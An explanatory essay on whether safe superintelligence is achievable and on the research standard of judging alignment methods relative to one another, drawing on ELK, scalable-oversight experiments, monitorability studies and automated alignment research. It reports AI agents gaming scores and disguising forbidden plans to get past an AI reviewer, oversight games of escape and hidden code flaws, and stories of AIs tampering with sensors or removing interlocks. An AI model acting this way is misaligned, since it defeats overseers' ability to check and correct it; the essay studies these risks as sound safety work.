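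The contest produced fewer distinct ideas than the number of entries suggests. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much they would converge. The rules also required a strategy to work in every plausible case, not just in our world. To defeat some of the winners, ARC had to add what it regarded as substantive pessimistic assumptions, and in one case it wasn't clear that the dishonest reporter could do the necessary calculations in practice. A proposal that fails only under such assumptions might still work in our world. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that a strategy covering every plausible case is hard to find, but much weaker evidence about q.

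No solution had appeared by the end of 2022. A 2026 theorem by Friedl and colleagues may come closest to explaining the difficulty, but it covers only training strategies that don't favour honesty over imitation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile moved to a broader problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda in 2026, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Ordinary testing can't do this for rare events. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. ARC wants to calculate the estimate from the model's internal computations, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

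The post illustrates this rule with the fraction of numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do. Sampling would suggest that about 52% of all the numbers do. An estimator of ARC's kind could start by presuming that half do and correct the count only for the 1,000 it has checked, so its estimate would stay close to 50%. This caution makes more sense for AI than for prime factors, because training may have shaped a model to look good to the people testing it.

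ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than sampling does, at least for networks with random settings. Trained networks aren't random, and their structure makes them capable. ARC hopes to record that structure as training creates it, since people might be unable to recover it from a finished network. So far, its researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. The post warns that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag". Stating this in advance is useful because it makes a later failure harder to explain away. The question of what behaviour to reward has received very little attention recently, and work on detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold.

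### Oversight across a gap in capability

Many alignment methods depend on people or trusted AI systems supervising a more capable AI, a problem called scalable oversight. Researchers can't yet test this on a superintelligence, but they can have weaker models supervise stronger ones and measure how the results change as the capability gap grows.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied oversight using four games. They measured general ability in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one they lose. They used the results of many pairings to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen AI was 400 points ahead.

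| Game | What the overseen AI tries to do | What the overseer tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its secret role from five villagers | Identify it and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer against an opponent | Pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Insert a hidden flaw into a program | Notice the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

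The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Success rates generally fall further as the capability gap grows. Debate seems to do better than the other three games, but its 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. A random player would almost never win the other three.

These numbers look bad for oversight, but they are projections from fitted curves, and some of the details are less discouraging. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at producing a working flaw but no better at hiding it. In Wargames, more capable models did better as the guard but not as the AI trying to escape. That game was role-play, with a third model narrating the story and deciding who had won, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

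Engels and colleagues also instructed the stronger models to defeat oversight. The success rates therefore measure how well a weak overseer can contain an opponent, not how likely a training method is to produce one.

Later experiments suggest that the size of the gap alone doesn't determine the result. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI answer a coding or logic problem and defend its answer, while an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker AI then judged whether the answer was correct. The last column below gives the change in the judge's score compared with when the judge heard only from the AI that answered. The score weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

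| Task | Stronger and weaker model | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |

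The critic helped a lot across the widest gap, 50 percentage points, and its effect differed sharply between two pairs with gaps of just under 9 points. In the successful pairs, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs. A computer could also check every answer, which won't be possible for many questions about a superintelligence's plans.

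Debate may help people in cases where it doesn't help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then to choose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, although about half of them had started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. The improvement among people is encouraging, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

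Researchers have also tested whether a strong model can learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts an experiment by Burns and colleagues, who trained a model at about GPT-4's level using only answers from a model at about GPT-2's level. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor and recovered a substantial part of the difference between them. But in large experiments on a related kind of training, the advantage eventually disappeared when the supervisor provided enough answers. One possible reason is that a model with enough examples learns to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault case.

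Developers also rely on monitoring, in which people or AI systems check a model's actions and written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might deteriorate. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on the institute's tests, that many of the properties that make leading models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable, though its measures are indirect and imperfect.

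This trend lowers q for developers whose only available methods depend on monitoring, but it is weaker evidence about methods in general. Developers may be able to slow the trend, since their design and training choices affect how easy a model is to monitor. The trend also makes apparent success harder to trust, because a misaligned model that nobody can monitor may look just like an aligned one.

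### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research, they might search far more widely than people have. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking.

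For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score, and shared the result with the other agents before trying again. The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance the method closed, combined across several tests. Methods were not allowed to copy behaviour from a more capable model, and the evaluation rejected any that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

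Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

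They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. A weaker AI did help align a stronger one, but the gap between the two models was tiny, with scores of 156 and 158 on a general index of capability.

These are impressive results for failures that people can already measure. Levin's search works because a computer can recognise a correct answer. The agents had a similar advantage because they received a benchmark score after each attempt and could see whether they had improved. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems, such as ELK, where flawed human judgement could let errors through. They point out that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, and that failures which appear only after days of work would be much slower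 to study. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

A superintelligence might pass all of these tests and still be dangerous, so success on them is likely whether or not safe superintelligence is possible. Suppose the agents would succeed in 95% of worlds where it is possible and 90% of worlds where it is not. Their success would then raise q only from 0.70 to 0.71.

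Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in others it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. An automated researcher that tried harder to hide what it was doing could produce a convincing false success, particularly on a problem where people can't independently check the answer.

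### From known methods to all methods

When oversight gets worse as AI agents become more capable, the cause may be a limit of one type of overseer rather than a general inability of weak systems to oversee strong ones. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges of four sizes tried to detect deception by AI agents of the same four sizes. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents became more capable. But a small judge achieved strong accuracy against agents about ten times its size when it only had to extract basic facts and a separate program checked the logic.

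Suppose that, even in a feasible world, there were only a 10% chance that today's methods would include a safe one. If researchers then established that every known method would fail on a superintelligence, the formula for a failed search would lower q from 0.7 to 0.68. Experiments on current models should usually lower q by less, because they don't establish that every known method would fail on a superintelligence. A single method that really worked would show that our world is feasible, however many others had failed.

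Failures would be stronger evidence of impossibility if they shared a cause that was also likely to affect new methods. The ELK contest provides some evidence of such a cause, since many different-looking proposals failed because they could produce reporters that imitate human judgement. But those proposals were all attempts to train an honest reporter, and a method that didn't need one might avoid the problem.

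Much of the disagreement about these failures is probably about s, the chance that the field would have found a safe method by now if one existed. Someone who thinks alignment research has been small, young and repetitive will put s at a few per cent and barely update. If they instead think capable people have already tried most of the promising ideas, they might put s at 80%, which would lower q to 0.32.

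## Why use the relative standard to filter research ideas?

Researchers who disagree about q, the probability that safe superintelligence is possible, can often still agree on which methods to work on. A method's overall chance of being safe is q × r, where r is its chance of being safe if safe superintelligence is possible. Suppose r is 0.5 for one proposal and 0.2 for another. Their overall chances of being safe are 35% and 14% if q is 0.7, and 5% and 2% if q is 0.1. The first proposal is two and a half times as likely to be safe in both cases, so an optimist and a pessimist can agree to pursue it.

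The relative standard can serve as a filter, meaning a rule for deciding which research ideas deserve more work. The best argument for using it this way is that the choice of method makes no difference in worlds where safe superintelligence is impossible, so a filter can ignore those worlds. On this view, a method that passes deserves more attention but hasn't been shown to be safe.

The argument applies only to choices between alignment methods. Someone deciding whether to fund alignment research or a campaign to delay superintelligence needs to think about q, because a delay could also help in worlds where safe superintelligence is impossible.

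### Counterexamples that suggest repairs

Setting universal objections aside also leaves researchers with the objections they can learn from. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes three proposals and how each failure led to the next idea. The first is much like the SmartVault's original design and fails for the same reason, which is that some plans only make the footage look good. The second therefore gives people AI assistants that point out consequences they missed.

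Assistants help by breaking a large question into smaller ones. But the AI may have learned how the world works by searching a vast number of possible models, and that search may not divide into pieces that assistants could handle. People would then have to trust a model they can't check or give up its useful predictions. In the third proposal, developers search for a model that people can understand with some help and that still predicts the footage well. The objection that a clever enough AI will get around any safeguard would have applied to all three proposals and would not have led to any of these changes.

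Something similar happened in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had suggested penalising any reporter that works with many different predictors, because a reporter that imitates human judgement needs only the footage, which every predictor supplies. The counterexample was a reporter that first tests whether its predictor is behaving as expected, and answers inconsistently if not. This gave entrants a definite flaw to fix, and two of them proposed also penalising reporters that are easy to convert into ones that work with many predictors. A reporter that obfuscates its workings defeated that repair too.

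One commenter on Christiano's post points out that computer scientists use the same procedure to write and check programs. Applied to alignment, it goes like this:

1. Choose a method.
2. Look for a world in which the method fails. If there isn't one, stop.
3. Add that world to a list.
4. Find a method that is safe in every world on the list, and go back to step 2.

Researchers don't have to consider every method and every world at once, which makes the problem much more manageable. But if an infeasible world gets onto the list, step 4 can never succeed, so the search fails even if some method would have been safe in our world. The relative standard lets researchers move the infeasible world to a separate list of hopeless cases and continue. Whether this is reasonable depends largely on whether they keep that list of hopeless cases.

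They also need to be careful about what they put on it. Step 4 can fail even if every world on the original list is feasible, for example when only method X is safe in one world and only method Y is safe in another. And researchers can rarely show that a case defeats every possible method. Christiano and colleagues hope their game will end with either a solution to ELK or "a test case that defeats all the algorithms we can think of". Such a case might be hopeless, or solving it might only take an idea that nobody has had yet.

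### When every algorithm looks doomed

Christiano expects that much of the time, all his algorithms will seem to fail in some plausible case. He first looks at the failure stories for hints about a new algorithm. If he can't think of one, he adds detail to the stories to see whether they still make sense.

His third proposal is an example. In its failure story, the AI predicts the world by simulating something like atoms and reads the recorded footage straight off the simulation. Such a model could predict the footage without any explicit account of how its atoms relate to cameras or people, so it wouldn't help anyone notice that a camera had been hacked. This story turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a physical world that includes the computer itself. But the AI could use a less detailed model that was still unfamiliar to people, and the same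 problem would come back.

If a failure story is inconsistent or contradicts something Christiano knows about the world, he may add an assumption that he thinks makes alignment possible. He then throws out the inconsistent stories and any others that violate the assumption. If he is left with failure stories and no new algorithm, he tries to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment could be impossible.

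This would be his second "victory condition". He hopes such an account would reveal the basic difficulties, for example by identifying empirical assumptions that any working approach would need. Jessica Taylor's early account of his programme adds that a fundamental obstruction would be "useful for convincing others that coordination is required", since aligned AI that can't compete with unaligned AI may need an agreement between developers to protect it. Taylor also expects an obstruction to show researchers which of their requirements to relax. On this approach, a case that defeats every method is among the most useful results and is worth publishing.

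Looking for both kinds of result may also be more efficient than looking for only one. A commenter on Christiano's post quotes Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for impossibility proofs about networks of computers. When she and her colleagues get stuck trying to prove that a task is impossible, they often switch to looking for an algorithm for it, and vice versa. She advises against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task may turn out to be possible.

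### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano gives an example of an added assumption, which he had set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to use it for.

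The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Suppose that people with aligned AI control 90% of the world's resources and unaligned AIs control the other 10%. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, people can copy whatever works for the unaligned AIs, so they should end up with roughly 90% of the influence over the future. This rules out cases where developers align their AI but still lose because unaligned AIs have a strategy that people can't match. Researchers can then concentrate on making aligned AI as capable as unaligned AI.

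The assumption could easily be false. Christiano himself worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai objected that "assumption" was a misleading word for what looked more like a goal. He thought the goal made sense only if flexible influence would get people most of what they wanted and the assumption was not too hard to make true. Otherwise, researchers might do better to seek a large lead over unaligned AI or get governments to coordinate.

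Christiano replied that he meant it as an assumption to use in arguments, such as one that a particular AI would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held. Dai accepted that use but thought that people, including both of them, sometimes slid from the narrow claim about influence to the stronger claim that things would turn out well.

In a separate comment, Dai argued that the assumption is unjustified as a default. An AI that respects its users' short-term preferences may also respect their mistakes, which an unaligned AI could exploit. Christiano replied that he meant to include broad preferences, such as wanting the AI to acquire flexible influence that its user can control.

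Whoever is right, Dai could dispute the assumption only because Christiano had written it down instead of silently dropping the inconvenient stories. A method that depends on the assumption is safe only if the assumption holds, so anyone who thinks it has an 80% chance of holding can discount the method accordingly.

Koen Holtman, another alignment researcher, writes in a comment on *My research methodology* that researchers are "way too reluctant" to add an assumption that would eliminate a worst-case story. He partly blames a habit from machine learning, where researchers usually assume nothing about the function they want a system to learn. An AI agent mainly has to learn how its environment behaves, so the same habit stops researchers from assuming, for example, that the environment contains a powerful body that oversees the agent.

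Holtman gives the example of an agent with three safety interlocks, which make it easier to oversee by making it less capable in specific ways. He admits that someone can always construct an unlikely story in which the agent is still unsafe. In one such story, the agent considers actions that would remove the interlocks from its hardware. Its predictive model wrongly forecasts that these actions would leave the hardware untouched and produce better results than any other plan. Holtman assumes that the risk of this error is very low, and suggests testing the assumption with simulations and real experiments. He asked Christiano whether such an assumption would be a natural step in his method, but got no reply in the discussion.

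An assumption that experiments can support seems better than one that nobody can check. But Holtman's assumption is about one design, while the strategy-stealing assumption is about the world and would help any method that produces competitive aligned AI. If researchers could add whatever assumption their method needed, every method would pass, since its designer could assume that its AI turns out to be honest. Holtman's example is much more modest, but it suggests that the field needs some limit on which assumptions count. Christiano's description leaves this to the researcher's judgement.

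### Which reasons for assuming the worst support a filter?

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst case, which he thinks researchers often confuse. Mary Phuong suggested dividing them into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to focus effort on worlds where they do. The second kind supports using the relative standard to filter research ideas, but it doesn't support a claim of safety.

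One reason to focus on bad cases is that their solutions are more general. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them, though they didn't believe this usually happened. A solution would also work in any easier situation, and if they failed, they would learn that people needed some other way to keep eavesdroppers out. Shlegeris suggests that an alignment researcher can defend a pessimistic assumption in the same way, and can add that nobody has yet shown that it makes the problem impossible. That condition is very close to the relative standard. If the assumption did make the problem impossible, generality would no longer be a reason to keep working under it.

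Another reason is that research does the most good where the outcome is in doubt. Shlegeris models this with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle. On this curve, an advance that raised the chance of success from 50% to about 52.5% would raise it only from 1% to about 1.1% in a much harder world. In an infeasible world, the chance would stay at zero. This is probably the best argument for ignoring infeasible worlds when choosing research, but it has no bearing on how likely they are. By the same reasoning, people who expect success should work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who expect failure should work on better ones.

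The reasons to believe that things will go badly are different. Shlegeris thinks that if a hostile AI is searching for gaps in its safeguards, people should look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible. The AI would use a gap even if no method could have closed it, so a system could be as safe as any method allows and still fail.

If the worry is instead that most of the systems training could produce are bad, then the proportion of bad ones matters. Training doesn't select systems for being harmful, so if half of the systems it might find are aligned, people have about a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Shlegeris writes that he confused these two situations himself until shortly before writing the post. Closing off some of the ways a misaligned AI could get through training achieves little if others remain, but making misaligned AIs rarer reduces the risk.

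Small dangers can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, but thinks there may be a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one happening.

| Reason to assume the worst | When choosing research | When claiming that a method is safe |
|---|---|---|
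| A solution to a hard case covers easier ones | Work on the hard case unless it is impossible | An impossible case may still be the real one |
| Research matters most where the outcome is in doubt | Ignore worlds where nothing would help | Those worlds count in full |
| A hostile AI is looking for gaps | Prefer methods with no known gap | A gap counts even if no method could close it |
| Most systems that training could find are bad | Prefer methods that make bad ones rarer | Estimate how common the bad ones are |
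| Many small dangers add up | Fix the ones that people can fix | Add up all of them, fixable or not |

The first two reasons justify leaving out infeasible worlds, but only when choosing research. None of the five justifies leaving them out when estimating how safe a method is.

### What would remain after a method passed?

Christiano doesn't expect his filter to produce a proof of safety. If he finds an algorithm for which he can't tell a failure story, his next step is to implement it and see how it works. He expects this practical work to need orders of magnitude more investment than the theory. For example, a theorist might show that aligning an AI increases its cost by no more than some fixed factor, but developers would still need experiments to learn whether that factor was 1.01 or 101.

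Before anyone used the algorithm where a failure would be catastrophic, he would want researchers to test it on inputs chosen to make it fail. He would also want them to change its training in ways that seem as harmful as possible without breaking the argument for its safety, then evaluate the results. He thinks theoretical and practical work should happen in parallel, partly because experiments may reveal problems nobody had thought of.

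Judging by cryptography, this testing would still be needed even if there were a proof. When Dai asked Christiano why the field's history didn't make him more pessimistic, Christiano replied that a layperson with some theoretical background could probably find attacks that a practical system's security proof doesn't cover. He guessed that this was true of the proof for SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, and that experts already knew of a significant weakness in it.

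### Do researchers record the objections they set aside?

The defence of the filter works only if researchers keep a list of the cases that seem to defeat every approach. The best evidence that they do is the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, in which Christiano describes a possible obstacle to nearly every approach he knows of.

His example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, choose a smaller number a, multiply n copies of a together, and divide the result by n. The number passes if the remainder is a, which is always the case when n is prime. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass every time. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. So a number can pass every time either because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number, and the test can't distinguish the two.

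Predicted footage of happy people could be similar. It usually means that people will be happy, but it could also mean that someone will tamper with the cameras. Christiano hopes that a computer can always efficiently tell such causes apart by examining the predictor's calculations. A computer can do this for prime numbers because mathematicians have found better tests. But the Fermat test was known long before those tests, and there's no obvious way to get from it to them automatically. So an AI might learn the equivalent of the Fermat test while nobody could find the equivalent of a better one.

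He gives perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of this hope is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If it is false, the approaches in the original ELK report are "complete non-starters", because training can't produce an honest reporter if no efficient procedure can recognise tampering. Studying the AI's internal calculations would run into the same problem. Debate between AIs would also fail if the best plans came from such a predictor, though it might fail by making the AI uncompetitive rather than by allowing tampering.

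This doesn't mean he thinks alignment is 80% likely to be impossible. He lists three further assumptions to try. Developers might make tampering harder than the task itself. They might make accidental tampering so unlikely that only an AI trying to tamper would succeed, and then detect the attempt. Or they might find a way to define what an AI "knows" and check that it understands its situation well enough to know when it is tampering. He also expects that even in fairly pessimistic worlds, these problems might remain manageable for a long time, possibly including the period when AI first exceeds human abilities.

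An AI in this position might disempower humanity without knowing, in any clear sense, that it was doing so, and someone could argue that this isn't really an alignment failure. Christiano thinks people should be very hesitant to say so while "knowledge" remains such a vague concept, because they could then use the gaps in their understanding to explain away every failure.

Other broad objections have been less successful. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the objection that any useful helper model might be too dangerous to trust received no reply. Shah's more general worry was discussed at length, but Christiano wanted a concrete story before he would count it. Requiring one is sensible in a search for repairs, but it favors objections that can be illustrated, such as the one with prime numbers that got a whole essay, and a true but vague objection may never be recorded.

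Some cases may also look hopeless only because of the requirements placed on a solution. A participant in the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) asked whether ARC would consider ELK solved if the solution didn't have to be competitive. If it would, a case that defeats every competitive method is a reason to restrain competition, and a government would want to know that. A useful record of cases would therefore state which requirements each one depends on.

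So researchers, at least at ARC, do record some of the broadest objections in considerable detail. But they record them as obstacles to particular hopes and don't combine them into an estimate of q. Christiano's 20% is for one conjecture, and his earlier 25–50% wasn't an estimate of q either.

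## Could the standard let a field declare success while the danger remains?

Ignoring worlds where safe superintelligence is impossible does no harm while researchers are only choosing between methods. But the people who decide whether to build a superintelligence will probably learn about the research from a summary, or from someone who has read one, and the condition "if any method is safe" could be left out.

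### From the paper to the boardroom

Suppose a research team shows that its method, M, meets the relative standard, and suppose that q is 0.7. The news could reach a company's board in four steps:

1. The team publishes its result: "If any of the 40 methods we compared would produce a safe superintelligence, M would." The team adds that there is about a 30% chance that none of them would.
2. A research manager summarises the paper: "M is as safe as any known method."
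3. An adviser briefs the chief executive: "No method is safer than M, and the reviewers have no outstanding objections to it."
4. The chief executive tells the board that the company has solved alignment, and the board votes to build.

Only the chief executive says anything false. The reviewers really do have no outstanding objections to M, because they set aside the universal ones.

The chance of catastrophe is 30% throughout. The losses used earlier were 10 for going without superintelligence and 100 for a catastrophe, so building has an expected loss of 30. A board that knew the real risk would have good reason to hold back, but one that believed the risk was 1% would expect to lose only 1 and would go ahead.

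Readers may take the condition for boilerplate and leave it out, because it would be the same for every method. Even if each of the three people who pass the news on had an 80% chance of including it, the condition would reach the board only about half the time.

One defence of the standard is that the fault lies in the reporting, since people can garble any result, including a pessimistic one. Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version for general readers in Daily Philosophy, Yampolskiy begins with the same qualified claim but later drops the "fully" himself, writing that "no version of human control over AI is achievable".

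This defence seems only partly right, because some results mislead less than others when shortened. If the team had written that M has a 70% chance of being safe, a careless summary might say "M is 70% safe", which would still worry a board. But if a summary drops the condition from a relative result, the result becomes a claim of complete safety. The team could make this less likely by putting its estimate of q in the same sentence as the result.

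### Should a field first show that its problem is solvable?

Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, but that nobody has done this for controlling AI, either by proof or by rigorous argument.

In ordinary computer science, checking whether a problem can be solved is often very easy. For example, a computer can always search a list for numbers that add up to zero by trying every combination. But that doesn't show whether a fast method exists, which is what people usually want to know. The nearest equivalent for alignment is Roko's existence proof, which describes a table that nobody could build. So even if Yampolskiy is right that this check is customary, it might not tell alignment researchers much.

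Most fields also start work before anyone has shown that success is possible. Mathematicians solved fourth-degree equations in the 1540s, then spent more than 250 years looking for a similar formula for fifth-degree equations, until Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of that kind exists. It was still reasonable for them to look. Abel's proof also ruled out only one kind of solution, and people can still solve these equations numerically to as many decimal places as they like.

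A company that builds a superintelligence puts people in danger, though, unlike a mathematician who looks for a formula that doesn't exist. The demand to show first that the problem can be solved is therefore much more reasonable for building than for research. A 10% chance of success can justify funding a search, but not building something dangerous.

The main pessimists don't base their case on impossibility either. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling the problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. He later explained that when he had called things "impossible", he had meant only that he couldn't see how to do them.

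A proof of solvability would therefore meet Yampolskiy's demand without giving Yudkowsky any reason to worry less. As with method M, successive summaries could even turn "a safe superintelligence could exist" into "alignment is solvable" and then into "alignment is solved".

### Ellen on funders and research plans

Part of Remmelt Ellen's complaint is that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had put tens of millions of dollars into technical research that would be useful only if a solution existed. Ellen wanted it to hedge by spending a few million on the hypothesis that no solution exists before it spent hundreds of millions more. Ellen compares researchers who test one alignment idea after another to medieval inventors who kept trying new designs for a perpetual motion machine.

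Suppose a few million dollars would buy a 10% chance of finding a convincing impossibility argument if our world is infeasible. With q at 0.7, 30 of 100 worlds are infeasible, and researchers would find the argument in 3 of them. If decision makers acted on it half the time, the money would prevent a catastrophe in 1.5 of those worlds. To do as well by improving a method, the same money would have to raise the method's chance of working in a feasible world by about 2 percentage points. That seems a lot to expect from a small addition to a large budget, so Ellen's hedge looks reasonable on these numbers. But the 10% is a guess, and a mistaken impossibility argument could discourage work that would have succeeded.

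People can fund alignment research without believing that a solution exists, just as they can fund a search for a cure. But some plans have assumed that there is one. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, and AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes its aim as solving alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, which would work only if a solution exists.

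Ellen also objects that research plans leave out the possibility that alignment is unsolvable. Ellen was responding to a post that encouraged researchers to attack alignment from many angles, and pointed out that some open problems in computer science turned out to be unsolvable, which was worth knowing because people could then do something else. One example was a theorem showing that a system that stores data across several computers cannot guarantee all three of the following: every reader sees the latest data, every request gets an answer, and the system keeps working when the connections between its computers fail.

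The post's author said he was open to impossibility arguments and sent Ellen a classic paper on such proofs. Christiano also counts an explanation of why alignment might be impossible as a victory. Ellen's charge fairly describes where most of the effort goes, but some researchers do allow for impossibility. An impossibility result also doesn't have to end a field. In the database example, engineers still build distributed databases, but they choose which guarantee to weaken. Alignment researchers might similarly learn that they have to give up competitiveness.

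### Wei Dai on the problems that leaders can see

Dai describes how success could increase the danger even if everyone reports that success accurately. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed until the problem is solved. One example is an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy an AI without realising that the problem remains.

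Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

The possibility that every method fails seems to be an illegible problem, because it doesn't show up as a failed test or a flaw that someone could demonstrate to a board. When researchers repair a method until it meets the relative standard, they remove all the objections specific to that method, which are the ones a leader is most likely to understand.

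Whether the repair does more harm than good depends on what the leaders would have done without it. Suppose q is 0.7 and a visible flaw makes a method safe in only half of the feasible worlds. If leaders would have used the method anyway, the repair lowers the chance of catastrophe from 65% to 30%. If they would have held back, it raises the chance from 0 to 30%. The expected harm equals the expected benefit when there is a 54% chance that leaders would have held back. This calculation favors Dai, since it assumes that leaders who hold back do so forever. If someone else would have repaired the flaw a year later, the repair only brings the same 30% risk forward by a year, and the harm depends on what researchers would have done with that year.

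Several people replying to Dai doubted that leaders hold back at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competitive pressure would make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that his argument still applies to any problems that do delay deployment. That seems right, but if there are few such problems, the argument covers much less of alignment research.

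Another critic distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people shouldn't improve something because others will respond badly, and said the usual reply is that "good things are good". Dai responded that people who work on making AI more capable could say the same, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe. The critic was more worried that solving legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and gave training models on human feedback as an example.

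Dai paraphrases an objection from Christiano that working on a more legible problem, such as aligning current models, may be the only way to get the skills needed for a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable systems. Another commenter thought the real disagreement might be about timing. If problems become obvious as AI grows more capable, researchers should solve them in advance and needn't spend much effort on persuading leaders. Deception may become obvious in this way, because it produces incidents that people can see. It is harder to imagine an incident, short of the catastrophe itself, that would reveal that no method works.

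Dai also applies his argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that now warns the public about AI. He thinks it focuses too much on takeover by a misaligned AI, so if someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no remaining reason to hold back, even though other serious problems would be unsolved. A result that met only the relative standard could have the same effect if it were reported as a full solution.

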